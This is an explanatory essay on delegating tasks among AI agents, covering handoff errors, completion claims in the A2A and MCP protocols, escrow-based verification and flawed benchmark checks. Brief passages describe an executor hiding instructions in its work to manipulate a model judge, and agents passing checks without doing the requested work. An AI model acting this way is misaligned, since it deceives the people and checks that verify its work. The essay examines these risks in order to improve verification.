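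Failures at different handoffs are often not independent. If all the agents use the same model, they may misread the same phrase. Suppose a chain has ten handoffs, and each one, tested separately, fails on 3% of tasks. The share of tasks that get through all ten is 97% if every handoff fails on the same tasks, but only 70% if each fails on a different 3%. Without knowing how much the failures overlap, we can only say that the chain's success rate is somewhere in that range. Shared mistakes put it near the top, but they're harder to catch, because another copy of the model is likely to approve them.

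The success rate can also change from one stage to the next, as it did in the simulated company. If every workflow stage had succeeded as often as the first, 46% of the tasks would have been correct at the end, not 24.5%. For approvals, the same calculation predicts 23%, close to the observed 22.3%. This match is a coincidence, because the second stage was harder than the first and the third was easier, so a formula can predict the final figure well and still be wrong about where the chain fails.

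Agents can also recover information lost in a handoff. If the receiving agents notice half of the faulty handoffs and get the missing information, the chance of failure drops to 1.5% per handoff, and 86% of tasks get through every handoff intact. Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents will instead carry out any request that seems safe, each acting as an "unthinking router" that passes on earlier agents' misunderstandings. They want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person. Each question delays the work, but an agent early in a long chain has more reason to ask, since every later agent will build on its work.

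Reducing the number of handoffs also helps. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* compares repeated handoffs to a game of telephone, in which the message gets slightly worse with each player. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more text for coordination than for the work itself. Anthropic recommends dividing work by the information it requires rather than by the type of activity. The agent that writes a feature should usually write its tests too, because it already knows why it made each decision. Research on Asian markets and research on European markets can go to separate agents, because neither agent needs to know much about the other's work. This advice is based on Anthropic's own experience, and the company gives no measurements of how much information the handoffs lost.

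When a long chain is unavoidable, the orchestrator can send the original request along with each new brief, so that the tenth agent can recover a detail the third one dropped. This can't supply anything the original specifier never wrote down, and a long message may distract an agent from its own part. But a short instruction such as "deliver the parcel and never enter the closed room" adds little to each brief, and including it ensures that the robot that finally carries the parcel receives the restriction.

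## Who decides that a task is complete?

In a chain of ten handoffs, the last agent tells the ninth that its work is done, and similar reports pass back up to the original specifier. Each agent that receives a report has to decide whether to believe it.

Three events can occur at the end of a task. The task is *in fact done* when the result meets the specifier's acceptance criterion, even if nobody has noticed. The executor *claims* completion when it reports that it has finished. The specifier *accepts* when it agrees to treat the task as complete, and it may then pay the executor or start work that depends on the result. The office robot's delivery shows how one of these events can occur without the others.

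| Parcel at the desk | Robot reports delivery | Office accepts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The office sends a second robot to look for the parcel |
| Yes | Yes | No | The robot searches for a parcel it has already delivered |
| No | Yes | No | The robot goes back and finishes the job |
| No | Yes | Yes | The office closes the task, and nobody looks for the parcel |

Acceptance is a better guide to whether a task is complete when the criterion is a matter of taste. If the criterion for a logo is that the shop's owner likes it, the owner's honest verdict settles whether the task is done. But the owner might still approve the logo without opening the file, or reject it to avoid paying despite liking it.

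### Who checks the result?

Falcone and Castelfranchi define *control* as an action that checks whether another action succeeded, or whether some state of the world holds. They distinguish four arrangements for control of a task that a specifier has delegated, each with its own risk.

- *The executor checks.* This is cheap, and the executor knows the work best. But it checks against its own representation of the task, so the executor with the email rule would pass its own work.
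- *A third agent checks.* An independent agent may notice what the executor missed, but it also needs a specification. If the owner tells it only to "check that the duplicates are gone", it may choose the email rule too.
- *Nobody checks.* An error then appears only when it causes trouble, such as a customer asking why no catalogue came.
- *The specifier checks.* The specifier knows best what it wanted, but may lack the time or skill to inspect the result. If it has to pay for work it accepts, it also has a reason to find fault.

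Giving up control can be sensible. If a delivery fails 2% of the time and each failure costs £20, an unchecked delivery loses 40p on average, so a £1 check isn't worth making even if it catches every failure.

Falcone and Castelfranchi add that the choice may be implicit in the agents' roles or past dealings. This creates another risk, that nobody checks the table because the owner expects the data team to do it and the team expects the owner to.

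### Telling the others before stopping

An agent can also be right that a task is over and cause trouble by stopping without telling anyone. In *Teamwork* (1991), the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque describe a shared commitment that prevents this, called a *joint persistent goal*. Two agents have a joint persistent goal to achieve p, for a reason q, if

- they mutually believe that p is not yet true;
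- they mutually believe that both of them want p to become true;
- until they mutually believe that p is true, that p can never become true, or that q no longer holds, they go on mutually believing that each has p as a *weak goal*.

An agent has p as a weak goal if it is still trying to achieve p, or if it has privately concluded that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant and is trying to make that mutually known. An agent with this commitment therefore can't drop the task as soon as it reaches one of those conclusions.

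Suppose one robot is fetching a parcel while another holds the lift for it. The first robot may discover that the recipient has already collected the parcel, that someone has destroyed it, or that the recipient has left the company. If each robot had only its own goal, the first could then reasonably leave to recharge, and the second would hold the lift until its battery ran out. With a joint persistent goal, the first robot has to tell the second what it found before leaving.

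When one robot sends another a message, the message may get lost. The second robot can send a receipt, but that can get lost too, and so can a receipt for the receipt. Over an unreliable connection, no finite number of messages gives the two robots full mutual knowledge, so practical systems use something weaker, such as one receipt and a time limit.

The theory also applies when the executor reports that the task is done and the specifier disagrees. They don't mutually believe that p is true, so the executor is still committed and has to convince the specifier or let the specifier convince it. But this assumes that they agreed on p. The shop's owner and the executor with the email rule never agreed on p, and the theory doesn't settle which of them should give way.

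### What "completed" means in A2A

FIPA's request protocol lets the agents announce that a task is achieved (*inform-done*), has failed (*failure*) or is no longer needed (*cancel*). But the exchange ends with the executor's report, so a specifier that disputes an *inform-done* message has to start a new exchange.

A newer protocol, Agent2Agent or A2A, keeps this feature. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), Google released the protocol in April 2025, version 1.0 became final in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations support it. A2A assumes that the specifier, called the client, can't see the executor's tools, memory or plan. The client sees a description of the executor, the task's number and state, and any messages and results the executor sends.

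The executor can answer a client's message directly, in which case there is no task and so no completion state. For longer work, it creates a task. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to version 1.0, lists the following eight task states, plus a ninth for a task whose state is unknown.

| State | Meaning | Can the task continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The executor has acknowledged the task | Yes |
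| Working | The executor is processing it | Yes |
| Input required | The executor needs something more from the client | Yes, after a reply |
| Authentication required | The client has to prove its identity or permission | Yes, after it does so |
| Completed | The task finished successfully | No |
| Failed | The task ended with an error | No |
| Canceled | The task stopped before completion | No |
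| Rejected | The executor has decided not to do the task | No |

The executor sets a task's state to "completed". In the sample program that Ghumare reproduces, the executor sends its result and then the completed state, with no step for the client in between. The client can send messages, look up tasks, follow their progress and cancel them, but Google Cloud lists no operation for accepting or rejecting a result. The "rejected" state means that the executor turned down the work, not that the client turned down the result.

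By the time the client has seen the finished result, it's too late to cancel the task. Under the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, trying to cancel a completed task or send it another message produces an error. A client that wants a change has to start a new task, which it can link to the old one. The A2A Project's *Life of a Task* gives the example of a client that asks for a picture of a sailboat and then wants the boat to be red. The first task stays completed, and the executor creates a second task and returns a second picture with the same file name but a new identifier.

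This rule lets other agents refer to a finished task knowing that it won't change, and trace each result to a single request. The A2A Project recognises that the client determines what is acceptable, and an earlier version of its page calls the client "the real judge". But the protocol leaves the client to track which versions it has accepted.

If the owner of the customer table finds that ten people are missing and asks the executor to restore them, the repair becomes a new task. When the executor finishes, the record shows two completed tasks, although the owner accepted only the second result. Judging the executor by its number of completed tasks would give it more credit for making and correcting a mistake than for doing the job properly the first time.

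An executor can avoid this by showing the client a draft while the task is still open. It sets the state to "input required", asks whether the result is acceptable, and sets the state to "completed" only after the client says yes. The client can ask for this in its first message, but the basic protocol doesn't require the executor to comply.

Tomašev and colleagues criticise A2A because a client would accept a task marked as completed without verifying it further. This criticism seems slightly too strong, since a client can inspect the result before using it. The more serious problem is that the shared record has no place for the client's verdict, so the executor and any later agent may never learn of it.

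### Completed with an error

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) mainly connects an agent to tools and data, whereas A2A connects it to other agents. A tool may take a long time to run, so MCP also has a task feature. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that tasks had moved from the protocol's experimental core to an optional extension.

In the Model Context Protocol, the tool's server returns a task number, and the agent checks the task's status at intervals. The status can be working, input required, completed, failed or cancelled. The protocol's definitions use "failed" only for errors in the exchange of messages. If the tool runs and returns a result marked as an error, the task still counts as completed.

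Suppose an agent asks a tool to merge two customer records, and the tool replies that one of them doesn't exist. The task's status is "completed", because the tool handled the request and returned an answer. This sensibly distinguishes a broken connection from a tool that reports a problem, but an orchestrator that reads only the status would record a merge that never happened.

| Event | FIPA request protocol | A2A 1.0 | MCP tasks |
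|---|---|---|---|
| The executor declines | Refuse | Rejected | No separate state |
| The work goes wrong | Failure | Failed | Failed, or completed with a result marked as an error |
| The executor claims completion | Inform-done or inform-result | Completed | Completed |
| The specifier calls off the task | Cancel | Canceled | Cancelled |
| The specifier accepts or rejects the result | No message | No state | No state |

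All three can carry a completion claim, but the two agents have to arrange acceptance some other way.

### Ways to settle a dispute

Tomašev and colleagues want verification to be a formal event that closes the task, releases payment and settles who is liable. They describe four ways to verify a task.

In *direct inspection*, the specifier examines the result. This works when the specifier has the necessary skill and access and the criterion is objective, such as whether a program passes its tests. Otherwise, the specifier can use a *third-party audit* by a specialised agent, a human expert or a panel.

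A *cryptographic proof* lets the executor show that it ran a particular program on a particular input and got a particular output. Some of these proofs are quick to check and reveal nothing about the data. A hospital's executor could analyse patient records and prove that it did the calculation correctly without showing the records to the specifier.

The last method is *agreement among several verifiers*. Each verifier judges the result separately, and those who gave the majority answer share a reward. The idea is that verifiers who can't coordinate will choose the answer they expect others to choose, and that this will usually be the true one.

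Paying verifiers to agree with the majority may not encourage honest votes when the truth is hard to see. Suppose three verifiers inspect the customer table, and each earns £1 for agreeing with the majority. One notices that the executor merged the records of married couples, but thinks there is an 80% chance that both of the others missed it and a 20% chance that both saw it. Voting to reject the table earns 20p on average and voting to accept it earns 80p, so the verifier that noticed the error has a reason to hide it.

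Tomašev and colleagues warn that an executor might hide instructions in its work to manipulate a language model acting as judge. A dishonest specifier might try to damage a competitor's reputation by falsely reporting a failure.

### Proving that it was the right program

A cryptographic proof may sound like the strongest of the four methods, but it answers a narrow question. Let x be the original customer table, y the finished one and P the executor's program. The proof establishes that

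y = P(x)

For the email rule, this means that the executor merged every pair of records with the same address. The owner wants to know whether the table y contains each person exactly once. The table would still be wrong even if the executor provided a flawless proof.

To get closer to the owner's question, the two agents can agree on a checking program R before work starts. R takes both tables, x and y, and returns "pass" or "fail", and the executor has to prove that R(x, y) = pass. The executor may then use any method, even a secret one. But R is also a specification, and if it looks only for shared email addresses, the misunderstanding is now in the checker instead of the executor's program.

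The proof also depends on the input x. If the executor used last month's table, it could prove that its program ran correctly and still return a table that lacks this month's new customers. The specifier must make sure the proof refers to the table it sent.

Proofs of this kind are most useful when both sides agree on the program and the specifier doubts only whether the executor ran it, as when a company rents out computing power to run a customer's own code.

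### Payment held back until the specifier objects

Errors may come to light only after the specifier has accepted the result, and agents may disagree about a subjective task even with detailed criteria. Tomašev and colleagues propose handling such disputes with *escrow*, in which neither side controls the payment until the task is settled. A *smart contract*, a program on a shared digital ledger, holds the money. The procedure has five steps:

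1. Before work starts, the contract holds the specifier's payment, and the executor adds a deposit of its own.
2. The executor submits its result, and the contract presumes that the task succeeded.
3. During a fixed period, the specifier can challenge the result by putting down a deposit equal to the executor's.
4. If an automatic check can't resolve the challenge, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides.
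5. The contract releases or confiscates the money according to the panel's decision.

Here, the specifier's silence counts as acceptance. The specifier doesn't have to formally approve every small job, but this is risky if they are slow to check the work. The owner of the customer table may not learn that people are missing from it until those people fail to receive the spring catalogue. If the challenge period has ended by then, the executor keeps the money, and only its reputation suffers.

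The size of the deposit matters because specifiers can be dishonest too. Suppose the loser of a dispute forfeits its deposit b and the winner doesn't receive it. The payment is F, and the panel makes the wrong decision with probability e. A specifier with a worthless result gains by challenging it if

(1 − e)F > eb

and a specifier with a perfect result gains by challenging it falsely if

eF > (1 − e)b

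The deposit must therefore be more than eF / (1 − e) to discourage false challenges, and less than (1 − e)F / e to keep honest ones worthwhile. The table shows the limits for a payment of £100.

| Chance that the panel is wrong | Deposit must be more than | Deposit must be less than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £11 | £900 |
| 30% | £43 | £233 |
| 40% | £67 | £150 |
| 50% | £100 | £100 |

With a reliable panel, almost any reasonable deposit works. The range of deposits that work narrows as the panel gets less reliable, and disappears when its decisions are no better than chance. This is a weakness in the proposal, because Tomašev and colleagues intend these procedures especially for subjective tasks that are hard to verify, where a panel is also most likely to be unreliable. A panel could judge the customer table fairly well once someone explained the married couples, but it would have more trouble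 deciding whether a logo was compelling.

### Signed reports along a chain

Suppose the shop (A) hires a data company (B) to clean its table, and B hires another agent (C) to compare street addresses. A has no contract with C and may not know that C exists. Under the proposal, B checks C's work and passes the result to A with a signed statement (an *attestation*) about C's part. A then checks B's own work and uses the attestation to check that B verified C's.

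Each agent is liable to the party that hired it, even for a subcontractor's mistakes. If C's mistake costs the shop money, the shop claims the loss from B, and B claims it from C. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest adding points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the original specifier for new authority.

A signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true. B may have checked C's work carelessly, or used the same mistaken rule as C. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that A must trust B's ability to check, and suggest that a third party certify B's procedures. B may also have a reason to be lenient, because rejecting C's work would make its own delivery late.

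Under the proposal, a specifier that accepts a result issues a signed receipt naming the executor, the task, the date and the specification. Including the specification lets later readers see which description of the work the specifier accepted. For the customer table, that description could accurately be "one record per email address" but not "one record per person".

### What developers have built so far

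Developers can already use the A2A and MCP task states. Several of the proposal's components also exist separately, including digital signatures, cryptographic proofs and smart contracts. TrueBit, a protocol from 2018, inspired the idea of paying verifiers to agree. But the complete procedure is a design, and Tomašev and colleagues don't test it.

They also identify missing connections between existing systems. For example, AP2, a payment protocol for agents, lets a specifier cap its losses by signing a spending limit. But AP2 can't check the quality of the work, hold the payment in escrow or take the money back afterwards. A developer who wants payment to depend on a verified result has to write custom code to link the two.

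Tomašev and colleagues sketch a new A2A field in which the specifier lists the evidence it will require, such as a signed log of test results. An executor that couldn't produce this evidence would have to decline the task before starting. Version 1.0 of A2A, as Google Cloud documents it, has no such field. It has a standard place for a signature on an agent's description of itself, but not for one on the agent's results. Developers can attach extra information to a task or write an extension, but this helps only if both agents understand it.

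## How can a result be compared with what was asked for?

Whoever has the authority to accept a result also needs a way to check whether it's good. Requiring one exact answer is usually too strict. If two executors clean the customer table correctly, one may sort the records by name and the other by postcode, and the shop's owner would be equally happy with either. Two results have *outcome equivalence* if they don't differ in any way that matters to the specifier.

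An ideal check would pass every result the specifier would accept and fail all others. Real checks sometimes pass a result the specifier would reject (a *false acceptance*) or fail one the specifier would accept (a *false rejection*).

### Four checks on the customer table

The executor that used the email rule returned 945 records, listing 15 people twice and omitting 10. A correct table has 940 records, including both members of ten couples who share an email address. The owner could check either table in several ways.

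| Check | The executor's table | A correct table |
|---|---|---|
| The number of records is within 1% of 940 | Passes | Passes |
| No two records share an email address | Passes | Fails |
| The records match a reference table, in any order | Fails | Passes |
| A person reads 50 records and looks for errors | Probably passes | Passes |

The executor's count is only 0.5% too high, so the first check accepts it. The same check would also accept 940 invented names. Nor is the tolerance an equivalence relation, because small differences add up. 940 is within 1% of 949, and 949 is within 1% of 958, but 940 and 958 differ by almost 2%.

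The second check passes the executor's incorrect table because the executor used the same rule, and it fails the correct table because the couples are still in it.

The owner could compare the result with a reference table, but doesn't have one. References are more practical in a *benchmark*, a standard set of tasks for testing agents, because somebody has worked out the answers beforehand. Even then, a program that checks for an exact text match would reject "12 High St" if the reference has "12 High Street".

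The person reading a sample can recognise a duplicate only if both of its records are in the sample. With 50 records chosen at random from 945, the chance of this is about 0.27% for each pair, and about 4% that the sample includes at least one of the 15 pairs. The ten missing customers can't appear in the sample. The owner would do better to choose 50 records from the original table and look for each person in the new one. This has about a 40% chance of revealing at least one missing customer, for much the same effort.

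### Tests that reject good code

Programmers often check code by running tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, uses tests to grade agents. The agent receives a description of a fault and the project's code, but not the tests. It passes if its change makes the tests for that fault succeed and doesn't break the tests for everything else.

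Three engineers reviewed each problem before it entered SWE-bench Verified in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each of these problems, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

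- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one, the tests used a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. An agent that solved the problem with a function of any other name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered work that the description didn't request. The original programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once. The description gave only one of them, but the tests checked all three.
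- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The audit covered problems that models often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But about 82 of the 500 problems were flawed, so at least 16% of the benchmark was unreliable.

Passing a flawed test can be misleading too. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered this parameter from the software's published release notes. It met the hidden requirement because it had seen the answer, so its success is weak evidence of how it would handle a new fault.

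OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that a review led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks among 731, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. In some of the broken tasks, the tests didn't check part of the requested feature, so incomplete work could pass. The engineers identified this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

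Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark, even if it passed every sound task. Some of these passes could be due to weak tests and others to lucky guesses or memory, but the score alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

### Would the maintainers use it?

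A fair test can still leave out much of what a specifier wants. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the tests in SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They were not told whether a person or an AI had written each change.

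The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human changes. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent would score 50% if the maintainers accepted its solutions to 34% of the problems. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests were unacceptable to the maintainers. The maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores.

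Some of the rejected changes left the fault in place or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or didn't follow the project's conventions. These conventions are acceptance criteria that the fault report leaves out, much as the shop owner left out "don't lose anyone".

METR's study shows that passing the tests was weak evidence that a maintainer would accept the code. METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after a maintainer objects. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also a year old.

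METR found far fewer false rejections than OpenAI's audit might lead us to expect. Maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a change worth accepting. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI counted problems whose tests *could* reject a correct solution, and a change that fails an unfair test may also be bad for other reasons. OpenAI also selected problems that models found hard. METR's sample is also so small that one case in 27 is consistent with a true rate of almost one in five.

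### Comparing the state before and after

When an agent changes records or settings, a program can compare their final state with the state the specifier wanted. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks that do this. AppWorld checks the state of the applications an agent has used to see whether the agent completed the task and whether it made any unintended changes. τ-bench gives agents conversations, tools and business rules, and checks the final state over repeated runs.

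The check for unintended changes matters as much as the check for completion. Let D be the set of changes the executor made, R the set of changes the task requires, and A the set of changes the specifier would allow. The result is acceptable if

R ⊆ D ⊆ A

For the customer table, R contains the 60 correct merges. The executor made 55 merges, of which 45 are in R. The first half of the condition fails because 15 required merges are missing, and the second half fails because the ten merges of couples aren't in A. A program that checked only the first half would accept an executor that merged all 60 true pairs and also the ten couples.

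Repeated runs help expose lucky results. An agent that gets a task right in 80% of independent runs has only a 41% chance of getting it right four times in a row. A specifier that needs the job done every week should also care about the chance of repeated success.

The difficulty is deciding what belongs in A, since a specifier can rarely list every acceptable way to finish a task. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such checks are wrong, using 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models judged each attempt from its screenshots and actions, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the attempts, including every one on which the models disagreed.

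| Benchmark | What its check compares | Attempts | False rejections | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer and its programs | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answers, web addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, with visual evidence | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Fields in business records | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | An answer from the open web against a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 |

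Overall, 15.3% of the recorded failures were not the agent's fault. WebArena, for example, rejected a correct list of five book recommendations. One OSWorld task required an agent to display the battery level on a machine that had no battery information. The WorkArena result suggests that exact checks work well when a task specifies what each field should contain, though 24 attempts are too few to rule out occasional errors.

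Dong and colleagues studied only recorded failures, so they couldn't measure false acceptance. False acceptance can occur when the final state doesn't show how the executor reached it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route. If the check covers only the places along the route, an agent could pass with driving directions.

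The benchmark's designers looked for both kinds of error before releasing it. Two people completed each task, and several AI agents attempted it, to find good solutions that the check would reject. The designers also searched for ways to pass without doing what the user had asked. When they couldn't make the check accept all valid answers, they made the instruction more specific or dropped the task. These changes make the scores more reliable but remove some of the vague requests that people actually make.

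### Asking a model to judge

A language model can judge qualities that are hard to check with a fixed rule, such as whether an email is polite. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) tests such judges on more than 1,300 attempts at web tasks. Experts recorded whether each agent had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself unnecessarily, and the benchmark compares their judgments with those of 12 model judges. Fixed rules rejected many attempts that the experts considered successful.

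How well a model judge agrees with people depends on what it can compare the result with. In Yu and colleagues' simulated company, three models voted using a reference list of actions, and their verdict nearly always matched that of human judges. The critic that checked Rosa and colleagues' planning files had no such list, and the researchers agreed with it only about half the time. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, the two models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure in 74 of 150 attempts.

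Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested judges on deciding how well an edited document preserves the meaning of the original. They had written a separate program to measure this for each of 52 kinds of document. The recipe program, for instance, reads the ingredients, steps and tips into a standard form. It treats 200g of butter and 0.2kg as the same, but lowers the score if 200g has become 800g. In effect, each program defines outcome equivalence for its kind of document.

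GPT-5.4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the programs' scores, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. For documents close to the original in length, the correlation fell to 0.47. The model tended to give high marks to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. Errors in the programs' scores may also explain part of the disagreement, but a program can easily detect a wrong number in a recipe that a reader might miss.

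Even an accurate judge can let through many bad results if most of the work it sees is bad. Suppose 40% of results are good, and a judge gives the right verdict 90% of the time on good and bad results alike. Out of 1,000 results, it accepts 360 of the 400 good ones and 60 of the 600 bad ones. So 60 of the 420 accepted results are bad, or one in seven. In general, if a share g of the results is good and the judge is right with probability r, the share of accepted results that are bad is

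(1 − g)(1 − r) / [gr + (1 − g)(1 − r)]

The next table keeps the judge the same and changes only the quality of the work.

| Good results in 1,000 | Good results accepted | Bad results accepted | Share of accepted results that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 720 | 20 | 2.7% |
| 400 | 360 | 60 | 14.3% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The specifier therefore can't judge how far to trust an accepted result just from knowing that a judge is "90% accurate". A second judge can help. If the two judges' errors are independent and both must accept a result, only 6 of the 600 bad results in the first example get through, along with 324 of the good ones. But if both judges make the same mistakes, as two copies of one model may, all 60 bad results that the first judge accepts still get through.

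OSWorld 2.0 limits its use of model judges. They account for 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score for any one task. They answer yes-or-no questions from a checklist, and the designers first tested each set of questions on correct results and on incorrect ones that looked similar.

### When the specifier reads the result

Some tasks have no reference answer and no reliable test, so the specifier has to judge the result directly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of direct judgment for two research questions. Each came from a then-unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the tables given to a predictive model no longer resemble its training data.

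Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model usage and more money for experiments. They couldn't look up the authors' findings. The authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference and scored them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, and the authors found a few of the results interesting. But one author, Viet Nguyen, said an agent had made "a huge leap" by concluding that no useful signal existed after trying a handful without success.

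These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they could spot weaknesses that an ordinary reviewer might miss. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems. But the agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own, and the reviewers mainly complained about weak evidence and unclear writing, so a preference for a different method is unlikely to explain the low marks. Two papers are too few to show how agents would do on research in general.

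The agents also had AI reviewers, one of which saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it noticed many of the flaws that the authors later found. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. They would have needed some good papers to measure how often the reviewer wrongly rejects them.

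Experts can disagree with one another and with their own field's past decisions, as METR found when maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes their projects had already accepted. NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same submissions, and the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. Kirgis and colleagues cite this as a reason not to rely on ordinary peer review. Such disagreement matters most for results near the borderline, and less for papers that score 1 and 2 out of 6.

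A specifier may also not know enough to judge the result. Li and colleagues note that a client can receive code that works but has broken something else, or a report full of charts based on the wrong kind of analysis. In such cases the client's satisfaction shows only that the result looks right. The owner of the customer table would have the same problem if the missing people were customers the owner had never met.

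### How much credit for part of a task?

Most of the checks described so far pass or fail the whole result. An agent that missed only the last step of a long task therefore gets the same score as one that did nothing. To distinguish such cases, OSWorld 2.0 also gives partial credit. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the partial score depends on how many the final state meets.

*RSIAgent* (2026), a study that uses the benchmark, writes out the two measures. If sᵢ is the score for task i, between 0 and 1, and there are N tasks, then

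- partial score = 100 × (s₁ + … + s_N) / N
- all-or-nothing score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

An agent can score very differently on the two measures. The table below combines results from *OSWorld 2.0* with those that *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports for two other models. The last column, calculated from the first two, is the average partial score on the tasks that the agent did not complete.

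| Model | All-or-nothing | Partial | Average on incomplete tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Qwen-CUA | 18.5% | 48.4% | 37% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | 41% |

The settings may differ between the two sources, so scores are best compared within each row. Claude Opus 4.8 earned more than half of the available credit but completed only about a fifth of the tasks. A task with many small requirements is hard to complete in full. If each task had 27 checkpoints and an agent had an independent 94% chance of meeting each one, the agent would complete 19% of its tasks.

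Partial credit is more informative than a pass/fail score when unfinished work has value. If an agent files 40 of 50 invoices correctly, a person can file the other ten. But an applicant gets no visa if the agent completes 40 of 50 steps of the application and doesn't submit it. Partial credit also helps developers see whether an agent is improving, even if users can't rely on it yet.

Partial credit can hide damage if it counts only the requirements that the agent met. The executor made 45 of the 60 required merges, so a simple scheme would give it 75%, despite the lost customers. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, gives a result zero unless it passes a few basic checks of whether it is usable. A result that passes earns points for meeting requirements and loses points for unintended damage, but the total can't fall below zero.

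Suppose the executor earns 1 point for each correct merge and loses 3 for each lost customer. Its score is then (45 − 10 × 3) / 60, or 25%. If the owner makes "nobody is missing" one of the basic checks, the score is zero. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* notes that designers can list a task's requirements but not every way an agent might do damage, so a penalty covers only the damage somebody thought of. Comparing the states before and after works better here because it can flag any change outside A, including changes nobody predicted.

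Moving the pass mark doesn't always change the conclusion. METR also asked its maintainers how close each change was to being acceptable, and counted 80% or more of the way as a pass. About 85% of the human changes met this lower standard, compared with 68% that the maintainers accepted outright. But the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores. Many of the rejected changes therefore needed more than minor fixes.

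### Undoing the work

A specifier with no reference answer can sometimes use the original document as one. In a *reversal test*, an executor makes an edit and is then told to undo it. If it does both steps correctly, the final document should be equivalent to the original. The test resembles back-translation, except that it compares the start and end of a piece of work.

Laban and colleagues used reversal tests to study long editing jobs. In one, a model receives a charity's accounts and splits them into a separate file for each category of expense. The model then merges the files back into one list ordered by date. It sees only the current files and the new instruction, so it can't refer back to the original. Laban and colleagues chained ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 edits, and used their programs to measure how much of the document remained intact.

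| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The three strongest of the 19 models lost about 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. Models often completed several round trips almost perfectly and then lost 10 points or more in a single one, and these large losses made up at least 80% of the total. Someone who checked only the first few edits could easily conclude that the model was safe to leave unsupervised. All the models date from March 2026 or earlier, and the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 took only 16 months, so newer models may do much better.

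The test has a serious weakness, because an executor that changes nothing gets a perfect score. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 examine more than 12,000 edits to see whether the models had tried to follow the instructions. The models had attempted all or part of the edit in about 94% of cases, but only part of it in 16.7%. A partial edit is probably easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high. When a document comes back damaged, the test also can't show whether the edit or its reversal caused the damage.

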